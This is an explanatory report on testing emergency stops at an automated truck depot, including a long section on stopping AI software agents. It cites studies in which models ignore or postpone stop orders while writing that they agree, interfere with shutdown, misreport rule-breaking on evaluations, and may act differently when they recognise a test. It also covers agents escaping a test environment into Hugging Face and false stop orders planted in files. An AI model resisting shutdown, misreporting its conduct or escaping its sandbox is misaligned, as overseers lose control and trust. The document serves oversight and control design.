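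An average can hide a short period of very long waits. The depot handles about 21,600 requests a month. If two hours of tripled demand made 120 trucks wait ten minutes each, the monthly average would rise only from 40 seconds to 43. The manager should also check the longest waits in each hour. On a normal day, about one request in 20 waits longer than 3.8 minutes and one in 100 longer than seven. If many more requests than usual wait that long, the queue is getting close to its limit.

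Many phone systems leave abandoned calls out of the average wait. If 80 callers get through after 20 seconds and another 20 hang up after ten minutes, such a system reports an average wait of 20 seconds, although the average for all 100 callers was 136 seconds. The depot should count every abandoned call and investigate any on the emergency line as a failure.

The network may drop some requests, so the queue on the operator's screen can look short while trucks stand waiting in the yard. Each truck should record the time from when it stops for help until somebody frees it, so that an engineer can compare the trucks' records with the control room's. If a truck loses its heartbeats, it brakes and cannot request help, so the control room should also list every truck that has stopped communicating.

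Spare capacity is the number of requests the operators on duty can handle in an hour, minus the number arriving. With two operators and 30 requests an hour, the depot can handle another 30 an hour. If one operator goes home ill, it has no spare capacity, even though the trucks are working normally. The control room's display should base this figure on the operators actually at their consoles, because the rota may include someone at lunch.

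The emergency line needs its own checks. Someone outside the depot can ring it at random hours, from both mobile phones and landlines, and ask whoever answers to move a particular parked truck. The line fails the check if that person cannot move the truck, even if they answer quickly. This check would also find a wrong number on the sticker that the fire brigade reads from the truck's side.

The depot also has to decide what a truck does when no operator answers. It is reasonable for the truck to stand still for the first few minutes, unless it is in the fire lane. After that, it could creep to the nearest marked bay if it detects a clear path. Otherwise it could flash a light to call yard staff, who need a way to release the brakes and tow it without the radio. A tester can deliberately leave some requests unanswered and watch what the trucks do.

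### Surge exercises

The daily figures cover ordinary days, so the depot also has to create a surge of requests to test how operators handle one. Sending simulated requests to the real consoles is safer than stranding real trucks. During the exercise, the trucks can be parked, or a second team can look after them from separate consoles.

The operators should not know the date of the exercise. It should begin with the usual number of people on duty, at an awkward hour such as 3 a.m. on a Sunday, because at 10 a.m. on a weekday every manager and engineer would be in the building. The testers then triple the number of requests and make some of them harder than usual.

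The exercise should last long enough for a queue to build. With two operators and three times the usual rate of requests, about seven trucks would be stopped after 15 minutes and about 16 after two hours, so a 15-minute exercise would make the team look much better than it is. The testers should also keep measuring after requests return to normal, since the two operators would need about 25 more minutes to clear the queue.

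Another exercise should reproduce the Wuhan stoppage by stopping all 50 trucks at once. At two minutes per truck, two operators would need 50 minutes to restart them. Stanford CIS pointed out that some of Waymo's stalled cars were blocking others, so staff may have to free particular cars first. At the depot, operators should restart a truck blocking the gate before one in a parking bay, even if the parked truck's request arrived first.

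The testers should also simulate the failures that a real emergency would cause. They can switch the control room to battery power, disconnect the main internet line, or send one operator home. During the surge, one tester calls the emergency line and another requests a radio stop for a simulated truck.

Before the exercise, the depot writes down what counts as a pass. The criteria could be as follows.

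- A person who can move trucks answers every call on the emergency line within 30 seconds.
- An operator breaks off other work and sends every radio stop within the usual time.
- No truck blocks the fire lane for more than five minutes.
- Extra operators are at their consoles within 30 minutes, and the queue is shrinking ten minutes later.
- Every truck that gets no answer does what the depot decided it should do.
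- Operators catch as many planted errors as they do on a quiet day.

The last criterion is needed because operators can shorten a queue by approving every request. If the average request takes 40 seconds in the exercise instead of two minutes, the operators may have stopped looking at the pictures.

Reserve operators have to start early to be useful. If two more start after 30 minutes, when about ten trucks are standing still, the four operators can clear the queue in roughly ten minutes. If the extra two take two hours to arrive, a third of the fleet will have stood still for much of that time.

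One successful exercise is limited evidence that operators will answer in time. If the team answers all ten emergency calls in time, the true share of late answers could still be as high as 26%, by the same reasoning as the 3/n rule. Ten calls in one night are also not independent, because the same few people answer them. A failure is more informative if the logs show whether the delay came from the network, the number of staff or the software that sorts the requests.

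The depot should repeat the exercise whenever the fleet grows. With 80 trucks and the same two operators, 48 requests an hour would arrive on a normal day and the average wait would be about three and a half minutes. A 25% surge would then use up the remaining capacity.

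## Checking that software agents can be stopped

A software agent does some of the depot operators' work. It is an AI model connected to tools and accounts so that it can act as well as answer questions. Each night the agent plans trailer moves. It reads the hauliers' bookings, sends moves to the fleet server, emails drivers about their bays and orders spare parts. On busy nights it starts sub-agents that each do part of the job.

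An operator can see whether a truck has halted, but can't check the software agent by looking in one place, because its programs run on several computers, some of which belong to other companies. Work that the agent has already set up can also continue after the agent itself has stopped.

### What has to end

An AI model only produces text. *The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026) points out that this text becomes an action only when a program carries it out. If the depot's model writes a request to move trailer 8, an ordinary program with access to the fleet server has to send it. The depot can therefore stop the agent by closing that program's account or cutting its connection, whatever the model writes next.

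The safe state has several parts, and the depot has to check each one separately.

| What must end | What could happen otherwise | Where to check |
|---|---|---|
| Calls to the model | The agent keeps choosing new actions | The model service's request log |
| Running processes | A script keeps changing bookings | The process list on every computer it uses |
| Working credentials | Any program with a copy can still act | Each service that accepts them |
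| Queued jobs and scheduled tasks | Old work starts again at 6 a.m. | The queue and the scheduler |
| Sub-agents | They finish their share of the plan | Model calls, processes and accounts in use |
| Actions already sent | A supplier ships the wrong parts | The records of the receiving systems |

A credential is a password, key or token that a service accepts as proof of permission. Ending a process doesn't cancel its credentials, and the process may soon start again, because many servers automatically restart a program that seems to have crashed.

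Nobody can recall a sent email, so an agent counts as stopped only when a person knows about each action it has already sent and has decided what to do about it. The same applies to half-finished work. If the agent has released a trailer's old bay but not yet booked a new one, stopping the agent leaves the trailer with nowhere to go.

### Why the agent's own answer is weak evidence

Asking the agent whether it has stopped is the quickest check, but the answer can be wrong. The model generates the answer from the information in its context, which may not include a task it scheduled earlier or the current work of its sub-agents. It can output "all work has stopped" without any program having checked.

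Models' reports on their own conduct are also unreliable. According to Help Net Security's *AI models cheat on cybersecurity evaluations, then fail to admit it* (2026), the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) ran five leading models through 475 tests each, and all five sometimes broke the rules of the task. When AISI asked them about it, they both named what they had done and called it wrong less than half the time. AISI doesn't think the models were trying to deceive anyone, but an inaccurate report misleads an operator whether or not the model intended it to.

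In *ShutdownMod*, Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues (2026) tested whether models obey stop orders by inserting them at various points in recordings of agents doing programming work and noting each model's next response. The models could check a digital signature to confirm that an order was genuine. Across 63,000 tests, the seven models failed to obey 0.8%, 1.4% or 3.6% of orders, depending on the set of tasks. The highest failure rate for a single model on one set was 11.7%.

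In the tests based on real developers' sessions, about 61% of the failures happened after the signature check had confirmed the order to stop. In 18.5% of the failures, a separate count that may overlap with the first, the model generated text agreeing to stop but selected the action to postpone. An operator who read only the text would have thought the stop had worked.

In an earlier set of runs without the signature check, models failed to stop 502 times. In 385 of those cases they gave no refusal, and usually they carried on with the task. A depot that counted only refusals would have missed about three quarters of the failures. These runs replayed recordings of single agents, so the percentages don't predict how often a team of agents at work would ignore an order.

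A dashboard that shows no activity doesn't confirm that the sub-agents have stopped if it displays only what the main program reports. Once the main program has ended, it reports nothing, so the screen looks the same whether the sub-agents have also ended or are still sending moves to the trucks.

### Two seconds or an hour

Suppose that at 2 a.m. an operator sees the agent sending trailers to a bay closed for repairs, and presses stop. The main process ends in 2 seconds and the dashboard shows "stopped". But the agent has already queued 60 moves, and a separate program continues to send them to the fleet server, one every two minutes.

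The queue program uses a token, a digital pass valid for an hour, which the login service issued just before the stop. The fleet server checks the token's signature and expiry time, but not whether it has been withdrawn, so closing the agent's account has no effect on a token already in use. By 3 a.m. the program has sent another 30 moves. The stop took an hour, although the dashboard suggested it took two seconds.

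The depot could shorten this in several ways.

| Arrangement | Time until the last move | Moves sent after the order |
|---|---|---|
| One-hour token | Almost an hour | 30 |
| Five-minute token that nothing can renew | Up to 5 minutes | 2 or 3 |
| Five-minute token that the queue program renews | About two hours | 60 |
| Fleet server checks for withdrawn tokens every 10 seconds | Up to 10 seconds | 0 or 1 |

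The third arrangement is the worst, even though its tokens look safer than the one-hour token. If the queue program can keep getting new tokens, it will work through the whole queue. Whoever stops the agent has to block renewal as well, and pause the queue so that the remaining moves don't start when somebody restores access.

### Running a stop drill

A stop drill is a full-path test for an agent. The testers need a copy of the booking system, simulated trucks and a supplier's test account, so that leftover actions do no harm. The login service, token lifetimes and queue settings must match the real ones, or the drill could miss the fault in the example above.

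1. The testers list everything the agent can use, including accounts, keys, open login sessions, queues, scheduled tasks and outside services.
2. They give the agent an ordinary night's work and wait until it has started sub-agents and filled the queue. They also start a few harmless agents that are missing from the list.
3. The operator on duty stops everything with the real control, and a clock outside the agent's computers records the time.
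4. From a separate computer, the testers try every credential immediately, then after a minute, ten minutes and an hour. They try to change a dummy booking as well as read it.
5. They collect the receiving systems' records and mark every action that took place after the order.
6. They search for remaining processes, model calls and scheduled tasks. They read the scheduler's list directly, because an hour's wait would not reveal a task due next Monday.
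7. Somebody decides what to do with each leftover job. The testers then restart the agent with new credentials and confirm that no old job starts by itself.

The first drill at the depot might produce these results.

| Measure | Result | Target |
|---|---|---|
| Time to last action sent | 59 minutes | 10 seconds |
| Credentials that still worked after one minute | 3 of 20 | None |
| Actions completed after the order | 34 | None sent after the stop took effect |
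| Planted agents not found | 1 of 4 | None |

Testers should measure the time to the last action from the receiving systems' logs, since the agent's own log may end when its main process does. The receiving systems' clocks must be synchronized, because a five-second error matters when the target is ten seconds.

The testers should name the three working credentials as well as report their 15% share, because a key that moves trucks matters much more than one that reads the weather forecast. Of the 34 late actions, 30 were moves that the queue program sent after the stop order, and four were parts orders already on their way to the supplier. A faster stop would prevent most of the moves, but the depot needs a supplier who can cancel the parts orders.

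The target time depends on what the agent does. If it sends 20 emails a minute and the depot can tolerate five after a stop order, the limit is 15 seconds. The operator may take that long to find the right screen, so the drill should also record the time between noticing the problem and pressing stop.

Finding every agent is harder than stopping the known ones. Two searches can help estimate how many agents both have missed. Suppose a search of process lists finds 12 agents, a search of network records finds ten, and eight appear in both. The first search found eight of the second search's ten, or 80%. If it found 80% of all the agents, there are 12/0.8 = 15. The two searches together found 14, so there is probably about one more. The estimate assumes the searches are independent. If some agents run on a supplier's computers, where neither search reaches, the true number is higher.

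A drill with a team of agents should begin while sub-agents are still starting others. If each agent starts a new one every five minutes and staff end one every 30 seconds, staff can't catch up once more than ten are running, so they first have to block the creation of new agents.

The depot should repeat the drill after every change, as it does with the radio stop. A new tool, a new account or a new version of the model counts as a change to an agent.

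### When the system can recognise a test

If stopping a software agent relies on its cooperation, the agent is part of the override channel. Its response depends on what it reads, which may include signs that the situation is a test. Unlike a welded relay, which stays welded whether or not anyone is testing it, the agent may therefore respond differently in a test than in real use.

Perez notes that in experiments on shutdown and related misbehaviour, the models often suspect they are being tested. This makes good behaviour in a test weaker evidence of good behaviour in real use, though it doesn't prove that a model behaves differently when it suspects a test.

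Suppose an agent recognises 90% of drills and always stops in those, but ignores 10% of all other stop orders. It will fail 1% of drills but 10% of real stops. The chance that it passes all of 100 drills is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or 37%. If it does, the 3/n rule will put its failure rate below 3%, less than a third of the true rate, because the rule is valid only if drills and real stops are alike.

More realistic drills reduce the problem. Biyani and colleagues found that outside judges were less likely to recognise tests built from real developers' conversations than tests built from standard benchmark tasks. The depot could base its drills on recordings of ordinary nights. It could also end every planning session with the stop control, so that a stop order is no longer a sign of a test.

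Wording an instruction to allow shutdown more strongly is a poor substitute for a control that can stop the agent. Perez cites an experiment with 13 models, some of which interfered with a shutdown in up to 97% of runs. Most became more likely to interfere when researchers moved the instruction to allow shutdown into the model's standing instructions, which take priority over a user's messages. The tasks were artificial. Perez notes that the corresponding rate was about 16% in a benchmark of realistic, harmless situations, among the lowest for any kind of misbehaviour it measured, but that is still too high a failure rate for an emergency stop.

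Text orders can also come from the wrong person. Biyani and colleagues hid false stop orders in files that agents read, in runs where the agents had no way to check a signature. One model stopped in 26 of 32 cases and another in none. The models that best obeyed genuine orders also tended to be the easiest to stop with false ones, so training an agent to obey more readily could make it easier for an outsider to halt the depot's planning.

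### Keeping the stop outside the agent's reach

The depot can avoid much of this by enforcing the stop in systems that the agent cannot change. It can put a gateway, a program on a separate computer, between the agent and every service the agent uses. The gateway holds the credentials for those services and never gives them to the agent. When an operator presses stop, the gateway refuses all further requests from the agent, however the model responds.

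Testers can then check the gateway without involving the agent. They send it a harmless request from a test program, press stop, and send the request again. Like an ordinary switch, the gateway can't detect that it is being tested, so a run of successful tests means the same as it did for the radio stop. The testers also have to try reaching each service directly from the agent's computer, because the gateway is useless if the agent can bypass it.

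Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) recommended much the same approach on 20 August 2026, after several incidents in which AI agents took unapproved actions. *NCSC Urges Stronger Controls for Agentic AI Systems* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that the advice is interim and that formal guidance will replace it. The NCSC tells organisations to make sure they can halt an agent immediately, if necessary by restricting its network access and its communication with the computers that run the model. It also warns them not to rely only on safeguards built into the model or the agent software.

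The NCSC also advises organisations to prepare by running agents in a sandbox, a closed environment that limits what they can reach, and blocking network connections by default where possible. For particularly risky work, it considers a disconnected environment with tools downloaded in advance the most robust option, according to the technology news site DIGIT. Each agent should have its own identity and only the credentials its task requires, preferably short-lived ones. Mascellino reports that the NCSC wants organisations to count software keys, permissions granted through other accounts and open login sessions, among other things, when they consider how much damage an agent could do.

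Giving each software agent its own account lets an operator stop one without stopping the others. If a depot's planning agent shares an account with the agent that sends fire alarms to drivers' phones, closing the account stops both. An operator who knows this may hesitate to stop the planning agent.

Short-lived credentials can work like the trucks' heartbeat. If the gateway must renew an agent's permission every 30 seconds, the agent loses access soon after the gateway fails or an operator withholds renewal. They also have a similar drawback, since a brief fault in the gateway could interrupt every agent mid-task.

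The NCSC also wants outsiders to be able to tell whose agent they are dealing with, according to Professional Security's *NCSC, comments on agentic AI*. Perez describes a case from July 2026 in which agents that OpenAI was testing broke out of their test environment and into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion without knowing where it came from, and OpenAI traced it to its own agents four days later. A victim can block an agent from its own systems, but only someone who controls the agent can shut it down. If the depot's agent floods a haulier with emails, the haulier needs the name and phone number of someone who can stop it, and a drill can include a call to that number.

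External controls can also have faults, and Mascellino reports the NCSC's warning that agents may find them. In an incident at AISI, test agents acted against real people outside their task. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) explains that the institute paused its riskiest tests, then tightened internet access and began monitoring tests as they ran before resuming most of its work. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) found that many of the properties that help people catch misbehaving agents are weakening, so watching what agents write may become less useful. That makes records from the gateway and the receiving systems more important.

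### Who may order the stop

A gateway helps only if somebody on duty is allowed to use it. Suppose the night operator sees the agent sending trailers to the closed bay, but only a contractor who starts work at 8 a.m. has permission to stop it. The agent then continues for six hours, even though the gateway works.

Perez looked for gaps like this in the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reported harms and near harms involving AI. Two AI models from rival companies independently classified 1,400 incidents by what had stopped the system and what could have stopped it. Perez set the questions in advance, resolved disagreements by fixed rules and personally decided some of the hard cases. Excluding incidents in which AI played only a minor part left 1,213.

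In 972 of them, or 80%, nothing stopped the system. Perez judged that a usable stop had existed in 340 of those cases but nobody had used it. In the other 632, a stop was possible but absent. In 506 of these, the technical means existed, but nobody had clear legal or institutional authority to use them or make someone else use them. Of the 241 stops that occurred, only 32 came from a technical cutoff built into the system. Companies, regulators and courts were responsible for most of the rest.

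The 80% figure is weak evidence about AI systems in general, because the database collects things that went wrong, and successful stops rarely make the news. The rules for counting a stop also seem hard to apply. Perez counted Uber's suspension of testing after the Tempe crash, but not a shopping mall taking its security robots out of service within days of one hitting a child.

The finding about authority depends heavily on how the gaps were classified. Perez treated deepfakes and similar content as legal gaps, although a reader could call many of them technical. The two models' judgments of whether a stop had been feasible matched in only about 60% of cases, and there is no such figure for their classification of gaps as legal or technical.

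The opposite is true for systems that act with little supervision. Among 35 such cases in which a stop was possible but absent, 30 lacked the technical means and only five lacked the authority. Half of those 30 involved vehicles and six involved software agents, which is too few to show what usually goes wrong with agents like the depot's. The depot should therefore check that it has both the technical means and the authority to stop its agents.

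Perez argues that talk of a "kill switch", also the title of a bill in the US Congress, hides the question of who may press it and on what evidence. Earlier NCSC guidance deals with part of that question. Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Publishes Guidance on Securing Agentic AI Use* reports that before deploying an agent, organisations should decide who owns it, who monitors it and who can stop it.

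The depot could let any operator on duty halt the agent without asking, but let only the shift manager restart it. If a supplier runs the agent on its own computers, the contract has to give the depot the same power, including at night and at weekends. The testers can check this by starting one drill at 3 a.m. on a Sunday and having the operator stop the agent without calling anyone.

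## What to do when a check fails, and what to show an outsider

Some of these checks will fail, and somebody then has to decide quickly whether work can go on. Suppose it is 10 p.m., 30 trailers are waiting, and truck 17 hasn't answered the hourly test command that shows whether its drive computer still recognises a stop. The duty engineer should answer five questions in this order:

1. Is the fault real?
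2. Does the truck still have an override that doesn't share the fault?
3. Could the same cause affect other trucks?
4. Is it dangerous to stop the truck where it is?
5. How long may it keep running, and under what limits?

### From the alarm to a decision

A single missing reply usually means a lost message. If 1% of messages get lost, 50 trucks that should reply every hour produce 12 missing replies a day. The test finds at most about seven faulty drive computers a year, so only about one missing reply in 600 comes from a real fault. The software should repeat the command before it raises an alarm. After three misses in a row, the chance of a real fault is about 94%, provided the losses are independent. Spacing the attempts a minute apart gives the truck time to leave an area of poor coverage.

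If a tester presses stop during a full-path test and the truck keeps rolling, the truck should stay parked until a mechanic has found the cause. Repeating the test until it passes proves little, because a worn contact that fails half the time has a 50% chance of passing one repeat and a 12.5% chance of passing three in a row. If nobody can find the cause, the mechanic can replace the likely parts and then require ten successful stops in a row. A contact that still failed half the time would have only about a 1 in 1,000 chance of passing all ten.

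Truck 17 also has stop buttons on its body. If its drive computer discards stop commands, the buttons still work, because they interrupt the current to the motor relay directly. The control room could switch off the heartbeat instead, though that would halt the other 49 trucks too. But if the motor relay is welded, the body buttons can't cut the power either, because they act through the same relay. The engineer should check the list of dependencies for a shared part and, if in doubt, have someone try a body button while the truck is in a closed lane.

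If all the trucks received the same software yesterday, the engineer should immediately send the test command to the other 49, which takes a minute. Hardware faults can share a cause too. At four welded relays per million hours, the chance of two or more in the same month across the fleet is about 1%, so a second one that month is a good reason to look for a bad batch or a voltage surge.

Parking the truck is usually safe, but not on a ramp where its parking brake may slip, or across the fire lane. The operator can use the ordinary parking command to send it to the nearest bay. If the whole fleet has the fault, the operators should park the trucks in an order that keeps the gate clear, to avoid a stoppage like the one in Wuhan.

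### Why the time limit comes first

The last of the five questions is the hardest to answer well at 10 p.m. On average, each truck needs a radio stop once every two years, and one in 20 failed stops injures someone.

| Time without a radio stop | Chance that someone needs it | Chance of an injury |
|---|---|---|
| 8 hours | 0.05% | 1 in 44,000 |
| 24 hours | 0.14% | 1 in 15,000 |
| 7 days | 1% | 1 in 2,100 |
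| 30 days | 4% | 1 in 490 |

A manager who decides one shift at a time whether to run the truck will compare a 0.05% risk with trailers that are already late, and will probably let it run. The comparison is the same every shift, so after 90 shifts, or 30 days, the manager has accepted a cumulative risk of 4% without ever considering it.

The fleet-wide total matters more. Automatic checks and tests together find about 44 dangerous failures of the radio stop a year. If the depot let each affected truck run for 30 days, it could expect about 1.8 failed stops a year from faults it already knew about. With monthly tests, hidden failures cause 0.09 failed stops a year, so nearly all the benefit of testing would be lost. If affected trucks could run for no more than eight hours, known faults would add 0.02 failed stops a year.

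These figures also hold only if the faulty truck needs stopping no more often than a healthy one. A truck with a failing drive computer may well need stopping more often. At ten times the rate, the risk over eight hours would be about 0.5%.

The depot should therefore write the limits down in advance, when nobody is waiting for a trailer. For a drive computer that does not respond to stop commands, the monitoring table sets the limit at the end of the trip. The shift manager may extend this once, to the end of the shift and for no more than eight hours, if the truck stays below 1 m/s and someone walks beside it within reach of a stop button. Only the safety engineer may extend it further, and must record a reason and a new end time. The engineer should not report to the person responsible for deliveries. Nobody may extend the limit for a welded relay or weak brakes, because the stop buttons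 on the truck's body depend on them too.

The rule should also work if everyone forgets about it. When the permitted time runs out, the fleet server stops assigning trips to the truck until somebody acts.

### Controlling bypasses

Somebody can also disable part of a truck's override on purpose. Suppose truck 22 keeps losing its heartbeat signal near the north gate, and a mechanic switches off its heartbeat timer to keep it moving. The truck no longer brakes when its radio link fails, so failures of the link become hidden. The rate of hidden failures on that truck rises from 10 to 79 per million hours.

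Some bypasses are legitimate. For example, a mechanic can't find a fault in a heartbeat timer if the truck brakes every few minutes. But someone other than the person who wants the bypass should approve it, and the approver has to know everything the disabled part did. The heartbeat also lets the control room stop the whole fleet by switching off the transmitter, but truck 22 would now keep driving because its timer is bypassed.

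The approver then decides how to protect people in the meantime. The substitute has to cover the same danger, so a flashing light on truck 22 is not enough. Keeping the truck out of the north corner and having someone walk beside it would be enough, as long as that person has no other task while doing it.

Every bypass needs an end time, and software should park the truck when that time comes. The bypass must also be visible to anyone who might rely on the missing function, or an operator might not learn of it until they press stop. The mechanic hangs a tag on the truck, the console shows a crossed-out stop symbol beside the truck's number, and each shift manager reads the list of open bypasses to the next.

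When the work is finished, a second person removes the bypass and an operator repeats the confirming stop that ends every test. Forgotten bypasses can be a large part of the risk. Suppose mechanics disable the radio stop 20 times a year and twice forget to restore it. If the monthly test reveals the mistake, each affected truck runs for about 15 days without its stop. That adds about 0.04 failed stops a year, almost half as many as all ordinary hidden failures cause.

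The depot can track bypasses by the share of truck-hours during which one has disabled the stop. This share adds directly to the probability of failure on demand (PFD), so a share of 1% adds 0.01, nearly three times the 0.0037 that the depot achieves with monthly tests. If the same bypass returns every week, shorter permits won't help much, and somebody needs to repair the radio coverage at the north gate.

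### Keeping override alarms apart from the rest

The trucks send many messages about flat tyres, low batteries and blocked lanes. An alarm about a broken override can go unnoticed among them, as the track alarms did at Fort Totten.

The automatic checks find about 39 dangerous failures of the radio stop a year, or one every nine days. That is rare enough for an alarm to interrupt people each time. Override alarms should have their own sound and place on the screen, and each should show which truck has the fault, what no longer works, what the operator must do and by when. "Truck 17 does not respond to radio stop. Send to bay by 22:20" is more useful than an error code.

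Pressing "acknowledge" should silence the alarm but leave it on the screen until the stop passes a test. If nobody responds within two minutes, the alarm goes to the shift manager's phone. If nobody responds within ten, the fleet server parks the truck. If a faulty update affects 50 trucks, the screen should show one alarm, because 50 separate alarms would hide their common cause.

Staff will still be tempted to mute an alarm that is often wrong. Muting an override alarm disables part of the channel, so it should need the same approval and end time as any other bypass. The depot should count false alarms each month and fix their cause. For example, waiting for three missing replies cuts the hourly test's false alarms from 12 a day to about one every two years.

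### Learning from a year of tests

The depot expects its tests to find 4.4 hidden failures a year. If failures occur independently, the chance of finding six or more in a year is 0.28, so a year with six is not unusual and gives no reason to change anything.

The chance of finding 12 or more is about 0.002. A manager who finds 12 should conclude that the assumed rate is wrong. The best estimate is now 27 failures per million hours instead of 10, with a 95% interval from about 14 to 48. At that rate, monthly tests give a PFD of 0.01. The depot would have to test every 11 days to bring it back to 0.0037.

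Redesign may be better than extra testing, depending on what failed. If nine of the 12 failures were welded relays, the depot should replace the relays with a better type. If eight of the 12 appeared in the week after a software update, testing after every update would help more than shortening the interval between tests.

The manager doesn't have to wait until the end of the year, because five failures in the first three months would happen by chance only about 0.5% of the time. But a depot that tracks many counts will see some unusually high ones by chance. If it tracks ten independent counts, each with a 3.5% chance of looking unusually high in a given year, at least one will do so in about 30% of years.

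Finding two or fewer faults in a year has a probability of about 0.18, so one such year doesn't justify longer intervals between tests. Finding none has a probability of only about 0.012, and it may mean that the tests are missing faults. The safety engineer can check by planting a fault, such as a relay held closed, in a parked truck and seeing whether the testers find it.

All these calculations depend on honest records. Suppose an operator tests truck 12, the truck fails to stop, a mechanic replaces the relay, and the second attempt succeeds. The form has one box for the result, and the mechanic writes "pass", so the form doesn't record the first failure.

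If everyone fills in the form this way, a year of monthly tests produces 600 passes and no failures. By the 3/n rule, the manager could then conclude that a test has less than a 0.5% chance of finding a dead stop. The true figure is about 0.73%, because 4.4 of the 600 tests found one. The manager would also have no reason to shorten the intervals between tests if failures became more common. The form therefore needs separate boxes for the truck's condition when the testers found it and when they left it. Faults that mechanics notice between tests also belong in the count.

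### What an outsider should ask for

A regulator, an insurer or a haulier whose drivers walk through the yard can't watch every test. The depot will probably offer them a certificate or a summary such as "98% of stop tests completed on time". Both can be accurate even if the stop doesn't work on some trucks.

Suppose the missing 2% is always the same truck, which is too busy to spare. After five years without a test, the chance that its radio stop doesn't work is about 14%, even allowing for faults found when someone needs the stop. That one truck raises the fleet's average PFD from 0.0037 to about 0.0064. An auditor should therefore ask for a list of overdue tests by truck, with the date of each truck's last complete test.

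The auditor should also ask for:

- the raw record of each test, with the time, load, speed and stopping distance
- the condition of each truck before anyone repaired it
- the hours during which each override was bypassed, with the reasons and approvals
- the time between each override alarm and the response
- the results of surge exercises, stop drills for software agents and inserted errors, including those that went badly.

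Raw records make invented results easier to find. Real stopping distances vary, so 50 results of exactly 7.0 metres suggest that somebody copied them. The auditor can also compare the test form with the truck's log, which should show a hard stop in the same minute.

A record with no failures deserves more questions than one with a few. If an auditor counts every failure against the depot, staff will soon stop recording them. The auditor would do better to ask what the depot did after each failure and how quickly.

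The auditor should then choose a few trucks on arrival and watch an operator stop them. The testers still close the lane and take the usual precautions, but nobody can prepare those trucks in advance. If the stop doesn't work on five of the 50 trucks, testing ten at random has a 69% chance of finding at least one of them, and testing 20 has a 93% chance. If it doesn't work on only one truck, ten tests will find it 20% of the time. A visit like this is therefore much more likely to reveal widespread neglect than a single bad truck. The auditor can also compare fresh measurements with the depot's records. If the forms give stopping distances of about 7 metres and the auditor measures 8.5, something is wrong with the forms, the trucks or both.

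Auditors have a reason to be lenient, because the company they inspect often chooses and pays them. Rif Saurous of METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, told a California Senate hearing that auditors are "under soft pressure" to stay on good terms with AI companies, according to CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases*. Experts advising the state have suggested that officials could assign auditors instead. That would reduce the pressure, but the officials would need to know enough to choose competent auditors.

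### Rules that require an override and rules that require proof

Some rules require a company to have an override, while others also require evidence that it works. Few do both for AI systems.

| Rule | Status in early December 2026 | Must an override exist? | Must anyone show that it works? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 14 | Law, with a disputed start date | Yes, for high-risk systems | Before sale, but with no set interval for later stop tests |
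| Functional-safety standards | In use; binding where a law or contract refers to them | Where the law or the risk assessment calls for one | Yes, through failure limits and periodic tests |
| US AI Kill Switch Act | Bill in a House committee | Yes, for the largest AI companies | Only after an emergency order |
| California's executive order of 18 September | In force, but it only commissioned advice | No | The advice proposes it |

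Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires companies to design high-risk AI systems, such as those that sort job applications, so that people can oversee them effectively. Where appropriate, these people must be able to disregard or reverse the system's output, and to interrupt the system with a stop button or a similar procedure that brings it to a safe state. Another article requires the organisation using the system to give this job to people with the necessary training and authority. The Act also requires testing before sale and monitoring afterwards, but it doesn't set a maximum failure probability for the stop or an interval for testing it, so a company could go years without pressing a well-designed stop button.

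The original Act applied these duties from 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying them until December 2027 at the latest for uses that the Act lists, such as hiring, and until August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. A company should check the current consolidated text for the date that applies to it, because summaries written before the change may give the wrong one.

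The functional-safety standards go much further on proof. For rarely used functions, IEC 61508 sets bands for the average PFD. The lowest of its four safety integrity levels covers 0.01 to 0.1, and the next covers 0.001 to 0.01. With yearly tests, the depot's radio stop has a PFD of 0.044, which is in the band for the lowest level. Monthly tests move it into the next band. To earn a level, the system must also meet the standard's requirements on design and systematic failures. A company that skips its tests can no longer support the PFD it claimed. These standards were written for equipment with fairly predictable faults, so they offer much less help with a tired operator or an AI model that may recognise a drill.

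The AI Kill Switch Act is at the other extreme. Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced it on 23 July 2026, two days after OpenAI disclosed that its agents had broken into Hugging Face. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) reports that the bill was still in the House Homeland Security Committee on 26 November, and that Lieu wanted Congress to pass it before the session ended. If Congress doesn't, a member will have to reintroduce it in January.

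The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), as drafted on Representative Lieu's website, would require some AI companies to "maintain a technical capability" to stop a model from running, cut off users or shut the model down completely. It covers AI systems whose development used more than $100 million worth of computing, if the company offers them to others and earned at least $500 million from them in the previous year. After certain serious incidents, the Secretary of Homeland Security could order a company to take such steps. The company would have to confirm that it had complied, and the department would verify this by audit, inspection or other means.

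The draft requires no test before that point. The department might add one when it writes the detailed rules, but it could also let companies declare that their switch works, in which case the full path might not be tested until a real emergency.

Under another clause, a company would commit no violation if it corrected a technical defect within 30 days of discovering it. This encourages honest testing, since a company that finds a broken switch has time to repair it without a fine. But if a company never tests, it doesn't discover the defect and the 30 days don't begin. The grace period would make more sense if testing were compulsory.

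The draft also requires companies to report when a system sabotages an order to shut it down or hides something from a shutdown mechanism, but only "outside of red-teaming or other structured testing". Under this definition, a company would not have to report an agent that evaded a stop order in a drill. Broadband Breakfast notes that the Hugging Face breach itself began inside a test of an unreleased model, so it might not have been reportable either. One argument for the exclusion is that companies may run fewer harsh tests if they must report each failure to the government. But regulators would lose the results most likely to warn them of a real failure. They could ask companies to report drill failures separately, without penalty.

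California has asked for proof more directly, but does not yet require it by law. Governor Gavin Newsom's order of 18 September told officials and experts to recommend changes to state law. According to Random Lengths News' *Newsom Orders AI Oversight, Advances AI “Kill Switch”* (2026), one idea was a kill switch for the most advanced models, with an independent organisation verifying "on an ongoing basis" that it works. CBS News' *Newsom order forms California AI panel to study "kill switch" creation* (2026) notes that the order doesn't require companies to install one. In 2024 Newsom vetoed SB 1047, a bill that would have required some developers to be able to shut their models down promptly.

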